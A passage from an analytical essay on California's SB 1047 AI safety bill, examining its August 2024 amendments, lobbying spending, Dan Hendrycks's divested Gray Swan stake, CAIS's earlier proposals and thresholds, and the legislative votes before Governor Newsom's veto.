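| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but some powers moved to another agency |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Partly adopted |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a safety plan in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Adopted |
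| Have companies publish their safety plans | Adopted |
| Apply the bill to fine-tuning only above $10 million, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if that was more | Adopted without the percentage |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Rejected |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Rejected |

The most important change concerned "reasonable care", the duty at the centre of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener had already used the phrase in February, in his office's announcement of SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the bill now made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken such care. This closely matches Anthropic's proposal.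 There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the final text than that CAIS did, since Anthropic's requests are public and can be compared with it.

Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns, though not all of them, CoinGeek reported. He told KQED that he also wanted to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor, given California's huge budget deficit. Calvin did not seem unhappy to lose the Frontier Model Division. He too mentioned the deficit, and thought there were "some fair points" in the doubts about whether a state agency could find enough money and technical talent.

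Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called the changes "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He said they placated a couple of leading companies and did little for universities or open-source developers. He had a point about whose concerns had been heard, but the amendments were substantive, since they removed a proposed regulator and the bill's criminal penalties.

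Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for. It thought the benefits now "likely" outweighed the costs, but was not certain. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred, and the Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for the auditors who would judge a company's compliance. Anthropic also complained, as Ball later would, that the bill's backers had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

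That criticism, from a company that by then leaned towards the bill, is better evidence of the backers' stubbornness than anything Gorrell produced. The main parts of the sponsors' design, which were the tests, safety plans, shutdown requirement, audits and whistleblower protections, all survived. But Jerry Hill, a state senator, had suggested a stricter standard of control to KQED in 2015. He considered a bill truly sponsored only if the outside group ran it throughout and even decided which amendments to accept. SB 1047 would meet that standard only if CAIS had privately approved the August changes, and nobody has shown that it did.

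### What each side spent

California's lobbying reports are of limited help in comparing the two sides' influence. Organisations that employ lobbyists report their total spending each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but they do not break that spending down by bill. They also do not have to disclose whether they drafted any bill text.

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September 2024, the quarter in which SB 1047 passed and was vetoed. According to CalMatters (2024), this was the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade. But $9.75 million went to two associations that were advertising against a pair of bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for everything else, and Google reported lobbying on more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying the governor's office and several agencies. CalMatters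 reported that some of Google's spending went towards fighting SB 1047, but the amount is not publicly known.

LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reports that Google averaged about $261,000 a quarter on lobbying in the first half of the year. In the third quarter, Meta spent nearly $366,000 and Amazon more than $918,000, again on all their business in the state. Wiener told LAist that Google's work against his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" in the Capitol and took place much more online. As the bill's author, he had good reason to complain about the company, so his modest estimate is credible.

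In all of 2023, the Action Fund spent less than half of what Meta reported for that one quarter of 2024. But the fund still had most of its money when the campaign began, so it may have spent far more in 2024. Its state reports have the same gap as Google's, though they come closer to measuring work on a single bill because SB 1047 was probably most of what the fund worked on in Sacramento.

Putting a figure on a16z's campaign is even harder. The firm's 14-page letter to Wiener was traditional direct lobbying, but its partners could post against the bill on X for free. The trade associations TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce also lobbied for many companies at once, so a member's own report can understate its activity.

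These numbers don't support the idea that donors close to effective altruism outspent the industry in Sacramento. They also don't show that the industry outspent the Action Fund on SB 1047, though the companies could have afforded to.

### The missing drafts

CAIS's lobbying arm helped write SB 1047, as the critics said. Calvin said so on two podcasts, and the Action Fund probably supplied much of the technical wording in the February version. But "in all but name" overstates its role, because it leaves out the outline Wiener had already published, his close involvement, the other two sponsors and, by late August, Anthropic.

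Neither side has published the documents that would show how much more CAIS did. The most useful would be the first full draft written after SB 294, along with the message it was sent with. If that draft came from the Action Fund and closely matched the February bill, Gorrell's phrase would fairly describe how the bill began. Emails between the fund and Wiener's legislative director would show whether his office rewrote the text it received or only formatted it.

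A draft from the legislature's own lawyers would not be enough to show whether the bill started with a senator or a sponsor; that would require the original drafting request. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* reported that those lawyers also draft bills unofficially for interest groups, at public expense.

Messages from the three weeks between Anthropic's letter and the committee vote could show who decided what went into the final version of the bill. If the sponsors fought to keep the Frontier Model Division and Wiener dropped it anyway, he was making the decisions, as Calvin said. If his staff sent the sponsors Anthropic's list and let them cross out what they disliked, the sponsors may have been the ones who rejected the three requests that failed.

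## Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

In July 2024 Dan Hendrycks gave up his shares in the AI company Gray Swan, about a week after critics of SB 1047 began asking about them. No other attack on the bill's backers affected the actions of one of them so directly. The charge was also unusually specific. It concerned one man, one company and a few provisions of the bill, so much of it can be checked against the bill's text.

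### From launch to divestment

Gray Swan sells products that make AI systems safer and harder to attack. Hendrycks co-founded it while running CAIS, and it operated out of public view until its launch on 16 July. Its first products were Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. The company already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, partly to measure how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks.

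People on X soon suggested that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, and by Wednesday he was answering them. He wrote that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the audits that SB 1047 would require, and that as an adviser he took no part in any such work.

Pirate Wires published the full charge on 19 July in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024). Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market for safety compliance that his own organisation had helped create, since CAIS's lobbying arm had helped draft the bill. Gorrell also feared that Gray Swan's tools might become the standard for deciding which models were safe, which would give Hendrycks power over the industry as well as money.

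Gorrell called Hendrycks's replies on X "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst", and he made two fair points. Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", so calling him an "advisor" understated his position. Hendrycks had also denied only a plan to offer audits, and companies change their plans.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance" of a financial conflict. He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks also announced the divestment on X. Gray Swan did not say what the stake was worth, who would take it over, or whether Hendrycks would receive anything for it.

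### Whether he had a conflict

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to use their judgment for others and also a secondary interest, often financial, that a reasonable outsider might expect to bias that judgment. The term describes the person's position, so a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in a case involving that company, even if the judge would rule fairly.

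A conflict of interest is actual if a person's duty and interest already bear on the same decision. It is potential if they would do so only after some further event, such as somebody suing a judge's company. It is apparent if outsiders have reason to suspect a conflict, but the decision could not affect the person's interest.

Hendrycks had a duty to CAIS as its director, and when he testified about SB 1047 he owed legislators his honest expert view. Nobody expects a sponsor's witness to be neutral about the sponsor's bill, so there was nothing wrong with his wanting it to pass. But his stake in Gray Swan could have given him a reason to want the law to require more testing than was needed for safety, and legislators could not allow for that if they did not know about the stake.

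Hendrycks's conflict of interest over audits was only potential, because Gray Swan would first have had to enter the auditing business. His conflict over testing was actual, though perhaps small. SB 1047 required developers to test their models, and Gray Swan was about to start selling a testing tool. On 2 July, when Hendrycks urged the Assembly Judiciary Committee to pass the bill, he was part-owner of a company that might sell more of its product if the bill became law. After he divested, he kept an unpaid role and his ties to his co-founders. Critics could still complain about how that looked, but he no longer had shares that could rise in value if the bill passed.

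### What the auditors would have checked

Hendrycks's main defence was that the audits the bill required resembled the work of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). He said auditors would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and would not judge whether the testing was good enough. If he was right, auditors would have needed an accountant's skills more than an AI tester's, and Gray Swan would have had little to offer them.

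The then-current text of the bill, amended on 3 July and reproduced by the bill-tracking site LegiScan, mostly supports him. From 2028, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor would report on the developer's steps to comply, any failures, and internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had enough authority. Developers would also have had to write their safety protocols objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. An accounting firm could do most of this, and the clause did not require auditors to run their own tests.

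But the audit covered compliance with the whole section, including its rules about quality. The safety protocol had to identify tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer's safeguards had to be reasonable. To confirm that a company had met these requirements, an auditor would probably have had to form some view of whether its testing was good enough.

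The clause could also be read more narrowly, with the auditor confirming only that the developer had made and documented these judgments. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to issue guidance on conducting the audits, which might have settled the question. Hendrycks described the clause's main purpose fairly, but he was too confident about its limits.

In his reply, Gorrell accepted that Gray Swan wouldn't be the independent auditor. But he argued that a firm like PwC could audit a developer only by using data that a tool like Shade had already collected, so developers would still buy such tools. Pirate Wires was right that the bill could create customers for Gray Swan without making it an auditor.

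The word "only" is an overstatement, though. The bill didn't require developers to buy tests from anyone, and a company that spends more than $100 million training a model can usually afford to write its own. Wiener and Hendrycks both told legislators that the largest companies had already promised to do this kind of testing. Some of those companies might still have bought outside tools, as might an auditor that lacked the expertise.

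Gray Swan's statement of 25 July was firmer than what Hendrycks had written on X. The company said that it was not, and would not be, "an AI compliance auditing company", and that it would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. This addressed Gorrell's complaint that having no plan to do something is different from ruling it out, although a company can break a public promise. The statement did not address his argument about testing tools. Gray Swan said it built products for AI developers of all sizes, which would include any covered by SB 1047.

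The company also said that its business model was independent of the bill. That is plausible, because the bill would have applied to only a handful of developers at first, and Gray Swan was aiming at a much larger market. Gorrell thought the company might use its British contract to promote a similar law in Britain. A simpler reading is that the British government was willing to pay for this work without one.

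Still, the company's position seems somewhat at odds with what Hendrycks had said at the hearing. He testified that SB 1047 would create "powerful incentives" for companies to put safety first, and that their voluntary commitments were not reliable enough. If he was right, the bill would have led to more testing, and companies that sold testing tools could have expected some of the extra business.

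### Where the audit clause came from

The audit requirement seems to have come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, not from Hendrycks. The bill offered only an "optional" scheme for accrediting auditors until the committee amended it to make audits mandatory, according to the committee's analysis for the 18 June hearing, *SB 1047* (2024).

The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that Wiener accepted those amendments at the hearing. The two main witnesses for the bill that day came from Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, while the CAIS Action Fund only registered its support through a lobbyist. Gorrell offered no evidence that the sponsors had privately asked for mandatory audits, though they may have done so.

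| Version of the bill | Outside audits |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Optional accreditation scheme for auditors |
| 20 June | From 2028, a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before a model's release |
| 3 July | From 2028, a yearly audit of compliance, with no state accreditation |
| Final text | The yearly audit, starting in 2026 |

Pirate Wires first reported that the Frontier Model Division would choose who could carry out audits, and later corrected this. Legislators had removed accreditation from the bill on 3 July, about two weeks before the report. The removal weakened the case against Hendrycks, because accreditation could have limited the number of approved firms and made a place on the state's list valuable. The July text let a developer hire any auditor that followed the profession's best practices.

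Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division would have issued standards and best practices, and developers would also have had to consider guidance from NIST. This weakens the case for Gorrell's fear that Gray Swan would set the industry's standards. Shade could still have become a standard through wide use, but that could have happened whether or not SB 1047 passed.

In August, after Hendrycks had announced that he would divest, legislators made the audits start two years earlier, according to the enrolled bill on Legiplex, another bill-tracking site. They evidently had reasons unrelated to his shares for wanting audits. The duty to test models was already in Wiener's 2023 outline.

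### What Hendrycks told the legislature

Hendrycks testified on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan launched. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he introduced himself as an AI researcher and the director of CAIS, and said that its sister organisation was a sponsor of the bill. He listed some of his research, including work on measuring the safety of AI models, but did not mention that he had co-founded a company in the same field.

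Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill, named four companies he had co-founded and said three were commercialising AI in some form. Ari Kagan, who supported the bill, had told legislators at the June hearing that he had founded an AI startup.

The comparison is a little unfair to Hendrycks. Stoica and Kagan were probably presenting their companies as credentials, and had no launch to keep secret. The committee's chair had not asked witnesses to declare financial interests, and each main witness had about two minutes. But Hendrycks could have disclosed his stake in one sentence, describing the company without naming it or its products. He could also have let somebody else speak for CAIS, since the bill had passed its previous committee 8–0 without him as a witness.

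Earlier disclosure probably wouldn't have changed the 9–1 vote on 2 July. Members asked the witnesses about voluntary commitments, penalties and the risk of driving investment out of California, but not about who would sell the tests. If they had known about Hendrycks's stake, however, legislators could have asked how much business the bill might bring to Gray Swan and considered the answer when he described the testing requirements as reasonable.

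Much of the force of Gorrell's article came from the fact that Hendrycks had promoted the bill before the public learned about the company. Had he declared the stake at the hearing, critics could still have objected to it, but they could not have said he kept it quiet. Had he divested before testifying, he would have given up the same shares he later did, and there would have been no financial conflict to report.

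The omission also weakened one of the backers' better arguments. They complained, with good reason, that Fei-Fei Li had attacked the bill in Fortune without mentioning a16z's investment in her company. Although Hendrycks's stake was probably much smaller than hers and he later gave it up, he likewise did not mention it when he spoke to the legislature on 2 July.

### Good faith, or getting caught

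After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible". As evidence, he said Hendrycks had parted with shares in an AI company worth some $20 million when "trolls" used them to attack his lobbying.

The $20 million was equity in Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down, not his stake in Gray Swan. Alexander corrected this in a footnote after readers questioned the figure, saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The figure depends on Hendrycks's own account, and Gorrell had not written about xAI. Alexander did not put a value on the Gray Swan shares that Hendrycks gave up.

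Some of Alexander's readers drew the opposite conclusion. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten wrote that Hendrycks "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar and only then divested". Another objected to the word "trolls" and wanted evidence that the critics were trying to cause trouble rather than pointing to a real conflict of interest.

The dates support these readers' explanation of why Hendrycks divested when he did. He still held the stake when he testified, and he gave it up nine days after the launch, when the criticism was already public. Gray Swan said it issued its statement because of his association with the bill. The critics were also right to question the stake, even if they exaggerated how much the audit clause would help the company.

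Alexander is more convincing about Hendrycks's motives. Someone who had backed SB 1047 to make money from Gray Swan would have had little reason to give up the shares and keep campaigning for the bill. Hendrycks could have stepped back from the campaign and kept the shares, or kept both and waited for people to lose interest. His choice suggests that he cared more about the bill than about the stake. It is hard to say how much more without knowing what the stake was worth, and a choice he made under pressure in late July is weaker evidence about his motives in earlier months.

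The divestment also does not amount to an admission that the charge was true. An advocate who thinks a charge is baseless may still give up his shares because he expects that answering it every week until the final vote would hurt the bill more than losing the shares would hurt him.

### The xAI role

Hendrycks had also been a safety adviser to the AI company xAI since 2023, a role that was public well before the fight over Gray Swan. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a conference biography, gives the same terms. Goldman reported that in November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, for $12 a year and no equity.

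If the xAI terms date from his appointment in 2023, Hendrycks already understood that owning part of an AI company could compromise him, which makes it harder to explain why he kept his Gray Swan shares while promoting SB 1047. But if he did turn down $20 million from xAI, he is unlikely to have spent months on a bill for the sake of a much smaller stake.

Opponents could have used Hendrycks's role at xAI to accuse him of helping Musk burden its competitors OpenAI, Google and Meta. But Gorrell's article does not mention xAI, and Goldman's later summary of the criticism covers only Gray Swan. Hendrycks had no shares in xAI and almost no salary, so anyone accusing him would have had to argue that he was acting out of loyalty to Musk.

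When xAI did come up, it was mostly in arguments about Musk, who had endorsed the bill. Several commenters on Alexander's post suspected that Musk wanted to hold back his rivals in California while his own company operated from Texas, but moving to Texas would not have freed xAI from its duties under the bill. Wiener had told the Judiciary Committee that it would apply to any developer "doing business in California", wherever it was based. One commenter suggested, more plausibly, that a company behind its competitors gains from anything that slows the whole field. That would give Musk a possible motive, but it is little evidence of a motive for an adviser who had no shares in the company.

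## Earlier statements on extinction and open models

Critics used two documents that CAIS had published in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, to interpret the bill. One was a famous sentence about extinction. The other, a filing with a federal agency, got far less attention but is much better evidence for the critics' case.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no law. CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

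More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed the statement on AI extinction, according to TIME. *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to announce it, listed signatories including Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks also mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use.

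Brian Chau based his charge of extremism on the claim that CAIS thinks extinction is likely. When he quoted CAIS's statement in Reason in August 2024, he left out its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The omission matters because governments prepare for both without thinking that either will probably wipe out humanity. Chau also wrote that the AI safety movement had "pushed to pause AI research". The 2023 letter calling for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, and CAIS's statement did not ask for one.

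Signing the statement also did not predict support for SB 1047. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known signatories, both signed it, but their companies, OpenAI and Google, opposed the bill, as Chau did. A company's position depends on more than its leaders' beliefs.

### The 10^23 proposal

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked the public how to hold AI systems to account. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) set a deadline of 12 June, and CAIS replied with proposed rules. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn quoted from them in a January 2024 essay, which Ben's Bites (2024) reproduced.

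According to 1a3orn, CAIS proposed special rules for "powerful AI systems". A system could qualify if it took about 10^23 operations to train (roughly as many as GPT-3), had about 80 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or scored above 70 percent on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects). CAIS offered these figures as examples, so it may not have been firmly committed to them.

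Meta's Llama 2, which many open-source developers were using by the time of the essay, had taken more than 10^23 operations to train. 1a3orn concluded that CAIS's rules would have "effectively" banned the model's open release. The essay quotes the thresholds but not the duties that came with them, so it is stronger evidence of which models CAIS wanted to regulate than of how strictly. It also quotes CAIS's assurance that the rules would cover only "a small fraction" of AI development, but that fraction could still have included the models open-source developers cared about most.

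Ball's August 2024 essay cited the proposal as an example of a de facto ban on open models larger than GPT-3. He dated it "earlier this year", but 1a3orn had already described it in January, and CAIS very probably filed it by the June 2023 deadline. The date matters because CAIS would look two-faced if it had asked Washington for a 10^23 threshold while promoting 10^26 in Sacramento, but if it asked several months earlier, it may have changed its mind.

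| Text | Computing power | Other ways to qualify | Minimum training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS filing, 2023 | About 10^23 operations | 80 billion parameters, or over 70% on MMLU | None quoted |
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Over 10^26 | Similar performance on common benchmarks | None |
| SB 1047, final text | Over 10^26 | Very large fine-tuning of a covered model | $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |

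The computing threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher than the one in CAIS's filing. Encode Justice told legislators that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. If it cost $100 million, a run of 10^23 operations at the same rate would cost about $100,000, which a startup or a university lab might be able to afford.

The filing supports the critics' claim that CAIS had wanted to regulate models people were already using, though SB 1047 would not have regulated those models. Anyone who thinks CAIS wrote the bill "in all but name" must also explain why it would have raised its own threshold a thousandfold. CAIS may have seen models of GPT-3's size do little harm, it may have settled for what Wiener could get passed, or it may not have chosen the number. If it settled, opponents had good reason to expect it to ask for more later.

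The March version of the bill did share one feature with the filing. Both could cover a model based on its benchmark scores as well as its computing power. This is weak evidence that CAIS influenced the early text, because other AI safety groups were also proposing benchmark tests.

### Why open-source developers expected the threshold to fall

Some open-source developers distrusted AI safety rules well before Wiener introduced the bill. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that restricting access to powerful models would leave them to groups that could afford to train their own or were willing to steal them. The bill's high threshold would reassure people who believed this only if it was not lowered later.

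In its filing, CAIS wanted to update the figure as algorithms improved, which 1a3orn took to mean lowering it. 1a3orn was probably right, because better training methods produce the same abilities from fewer operations.

The March version of SB 1047 would have had a similar effect without anyone changing the 10^26 threshold. One clause covered smaller models that matched the performance of a 10^26 model, so more of them would have come under the bill as methods improved. In From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, Chau correctly warned that this clause would catch efficient startups. But the version that the Assembly's privacy committee considered in June did not include the clause and had a $100 million floor.

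That committee then let a state regulator reset the computing figures from 2027, which created a new way for the threshold to fall. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, and noted that the European Union already used that figure. The staff had therefore considered the tenfold cut that some developers feared, though they thought the threshold might equally need to rise.

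However, the regulator could not change the $100 million minimum. Even if it had adopted CAIS's old figure of 10^23, the bill would have covered a new model only if its training cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, larger models would also have fallen below the minimum, and the committee's staff warned that legislators might have to lower it for that reason. Developers could still worry that a later legislature would lower it.

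Developers who fine-tuned other people's models had a better complaint, because until August the bill set no minimum spending threshold for them. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that the regulator could "arbitrarily change" the fine-tuning threshold and force small teams to hire auditors. "Arbitrarily" was too strong, since the regulator had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards. The rule also applied only to people who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered.

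But the committee's staff had given reasons to think the fine-tuning threshold was too high. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The staff put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training text. A regulator could have used this to justify a much lower threshold, and anyone who crossed it would have taken over the original developer's responsibility for the model. The $10 million floor that legislators added in August largely solved this problem.

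Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised their concerns about open source in a joint letter to Wiener (Mozilla 2024) without attacking anyone's motives. They supported the goal of responsible development and thanked his office for listening. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) proposed regulating the deployment of models but not their release. Companies such as OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to models they run themselves, so a law on releases would fall mainly on open developers. Under this proposal, the bill's threshold would no longer matter to someone who only published a model's weights. However, criminals can also deploy a published model, and they are the least likely to obey a law on deployment.

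### Hendrycks and the 80 percent

Jeffries wrote in May 2024 that Hendrycks saw an 80 percent chance "that AI will kill us all". In TIME's profile of Hendrycks, that figure was conditional on an international AI arms race, which he worried militaries would start unless countries coordinated. He predicted an 80 percent chance that such a race would end in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

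The condition can change the total considerably. Someone who put the chance of an arms race at 50 percent and the risk without one at 10 percent would have a p(doom) of 45 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since the profile does not give Hendrycks's own. Jeffries cited no source for his figure and may have had a blunter statement in mind. Hendrycks was very pessimistic, telling TIME that within 20 years either his job would have been automated or he and everyone else would be dead.

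Jeffries's main mistake was thinking that this number revealed the bill's purpose. In the profile, Hendrycks called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction" and said the most dangerous competition would be between countries. A California law on companies could do little about that. The final text of SB 1047 also waived the bill's main duties where they would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with the federal government. Anyone designing a bill to address the arms race Hendrycks described would have had reason to omit that exemption.

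### Proposals from other groups

Ball's essay also described ideas from three organisations that did not sponsor SB 1047. Gladstone AI had suggested making it a felony to release open models far smaller than Meta's Llama 3. The startup Conjecture wanted a single multinational consortium to develop advanced AI and wanted all development outside it to be illegal. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had suggested that Western governments acquire all advanced AI chips. Ball named the source of each proposal and did not claim that CAIS had endorsed any of them, but he used them to explain the thinking behind Wiener's bill.

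An ally's proposal is fair evidence of what CAIS wanted if CAIS endorsed it or if parts of it appeared in the bill. Ball did not show that either was true. Gladstone AI registered its support for SB 1047 before the June hearing, but that does not show that CAIS supported Gladstone's felony proposal. Conjecture and GovAI were not on that list of supporters. GovAI is a separate nonprofit based in Oxford, and its researchers had answered the same federal request as CAIS in their own filing, *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023).

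The bill also differed greatly from these ideas. It did not make releasing a model a crime, and any company could train a covered model if it met the safety requirements. The state would have planned a public computing cluster but would not have taken anyone's chips.

Ball could have found a better example in The Future Society, a think tank that supported the bill and whose joint letter the committee's staff quoted. According to 1a3orn, one of its policy papers had proposed rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations. The rules would have required providers to be able to withdraw models after deployment, which open developers cannot do. Open-source developers feared a similar requirement from SB 1047's shutdown clause. However, The Future Society was only one supporter among many, and the clause's final version covered only copies that the developer controlled.

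The Center for AI Policy, which is easy to confuse with SB 1047's sponsor, CAIS, wanted a much harsher policy than the bill. It called for a federal authority to license frontier AI and for strict liability for severe harms, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. SB 1047 had no licences and required reasonable care.

Together, these proposals support the more modest claim that many people in AI safety wanted tight limits on powerful open models. Developers could reasonably expect some of these people to push for stricter laws if SB 1047 passed.

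### Critics who wanted different rules

Alex Hanna did not want to speed up AI development, but she too thought that existential risk had taken up too much of the debate. She was head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit created by former Google researchers in AI ethics. In a CalMatters article that KQED republished, she said that California's lawmakers had paid too little attention to specific forms of discrimination. She would rather they considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. Unlike Chau, who wanted lawmakers to leave AI research alone, Hanna wanted them to regulate uses of AI that were already hurting people, and her argument did not depend on what CAIS believed or who funded it.

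The failure of another bill that year, AB 2930, gives her some support. The bill would have required developers to assess the impact of their AI systems, with fines of $25,000 for each discriminatory use. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment.

SB 1047 probably did not crowd out AB 2930. Bauer-Kahan was working on both problems, since she also chaired the committee that made SB 1047's audits mandatory. AB 2930 faced lobbying from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and opposition from nearly 100 companies in many industries, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. That explains its failure better than a lack of attention does. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, regretted the "gaping holes" left in California's rules but called the passage of Wiener's bill important progress.

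### Judging the text alone

SB 1047 never mentions extinction, and its supporters could reply that legislators were voting on its text, not on CAIS's old documents. That reply holds for the duties the bill spelled out, such as testing a model and publishing a safety plan, which would have been the same whatever its drafters feared.

The Assembly committee's staff also connected the bill with extinction. In their June analysis, they quoted CAIS's statement and a letter from AI company employees who feared a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They described the amended bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. Legislators had this analysis when they voted 8–0 for the bill.

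The bill also left some questions open. Its definition of critical harm included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and a state agency would have issued guidance on unreasonable risks and reset the computing thresholds. A sponsor's earlier proposals help predict such decisions if the sponsor, or people who share its views, will make them.

That was unlikely under the final bill, which required the Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The bill reserved one seat each for an AI safety expert, the open-source community and the AI industry, and it barred members from taking instructions from anyone else. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, so the governor's views on AI would have been a better guide to the 2027 threshold than CAIS's 2023 filing.

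## Whether attacks on the backers helped defeat the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both houses had passed it, so attacks on its backers could have helped defeat it only by influencing him, either directly or through people he listened to. One explanation of the veto is that the "doomer" label made the bill too embarrassing to sign. Other explanations are that Newsom was persuaded by wealthy allies and well-connected lobbyists, or by academics and members of Congress who objected to the text. Newsom said the bill regulated AI models by their size and not by their risks. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a donor could have repeated a professor's argument to him.

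### The attacks and the votes

If the label had frightened legislators, the bill should have lost support as the attacks spread. It lost very little.

| Attack in 2024 | Vote that followed |
|---|---|
| 26 May: Jeffries writes about Hendrycks's "true intentions" | 18 June, Assembly privacy committee: 8–0 |
| June: Chau calls CAIS an "extremist organization" | 2 July, Assembly Judiciary Committee: 9–1 |
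| 19 July: Gorrell writes about Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan | 15 August, Assembly Appropriations Committee: 11–3 |
| 21 August: Ball's essay on the forces behind the bill | 28 August, full Assembly: 48–16 |

On 13 August, Pirate Wires reported that criticism had reached "a fever pitch". Two weeks later the Assembly passed the bill by three to one.

Opposition grew in the Senate, where the vote went from 32–1 in May to 30–9 in August. But about seven of the 40 senators did not vote in May, compared with one in August. The bill lost a net two supporters, and most of the new opponents had probably not voted the first time. The attacks may have helped some of them decide. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, may have too. She personally urged state lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote, according to the Politico report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash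 AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024).

The votes are weaker evidence of what Newsom thought. White and Korte write that critics put more of their hopes in him with each vote, and a Democrat who expected a veto could support a colleague's bill with little risk.

### What opponents put in writing

Newsom's veto message does not mention effective altruism, CAIS, its donors or "doomers". He called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that he disagreed with anyone who says "there's no problem here to solve", which fairly describes what many accelerationists thought.

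Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he preferred not to publish. But his veto message adopted the backers' main premise, and if he had thought they were an embarrassment, mentioning them would have given him an easy excuse.

The Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill were also polite about its backers. In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren told Wiener she was "confident of the good intentions" behind it. Eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Press accounts quote their objections to the text but no remarks about donors or effective altruists. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), then wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, and did not mention the backers' beliefs or money either. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker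 of the House, criticised the bill again on KQED but still credited it with good intentions.

In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) thanked Wiener for his leadership and argued that Congress should regulate the most advanced models. Jason Kwon signed the letter a year before he joined the attacks on safety advocates' motives. Either he did not yet doubt those motives, or he did not think voicing his doubts would help him with a state senator.

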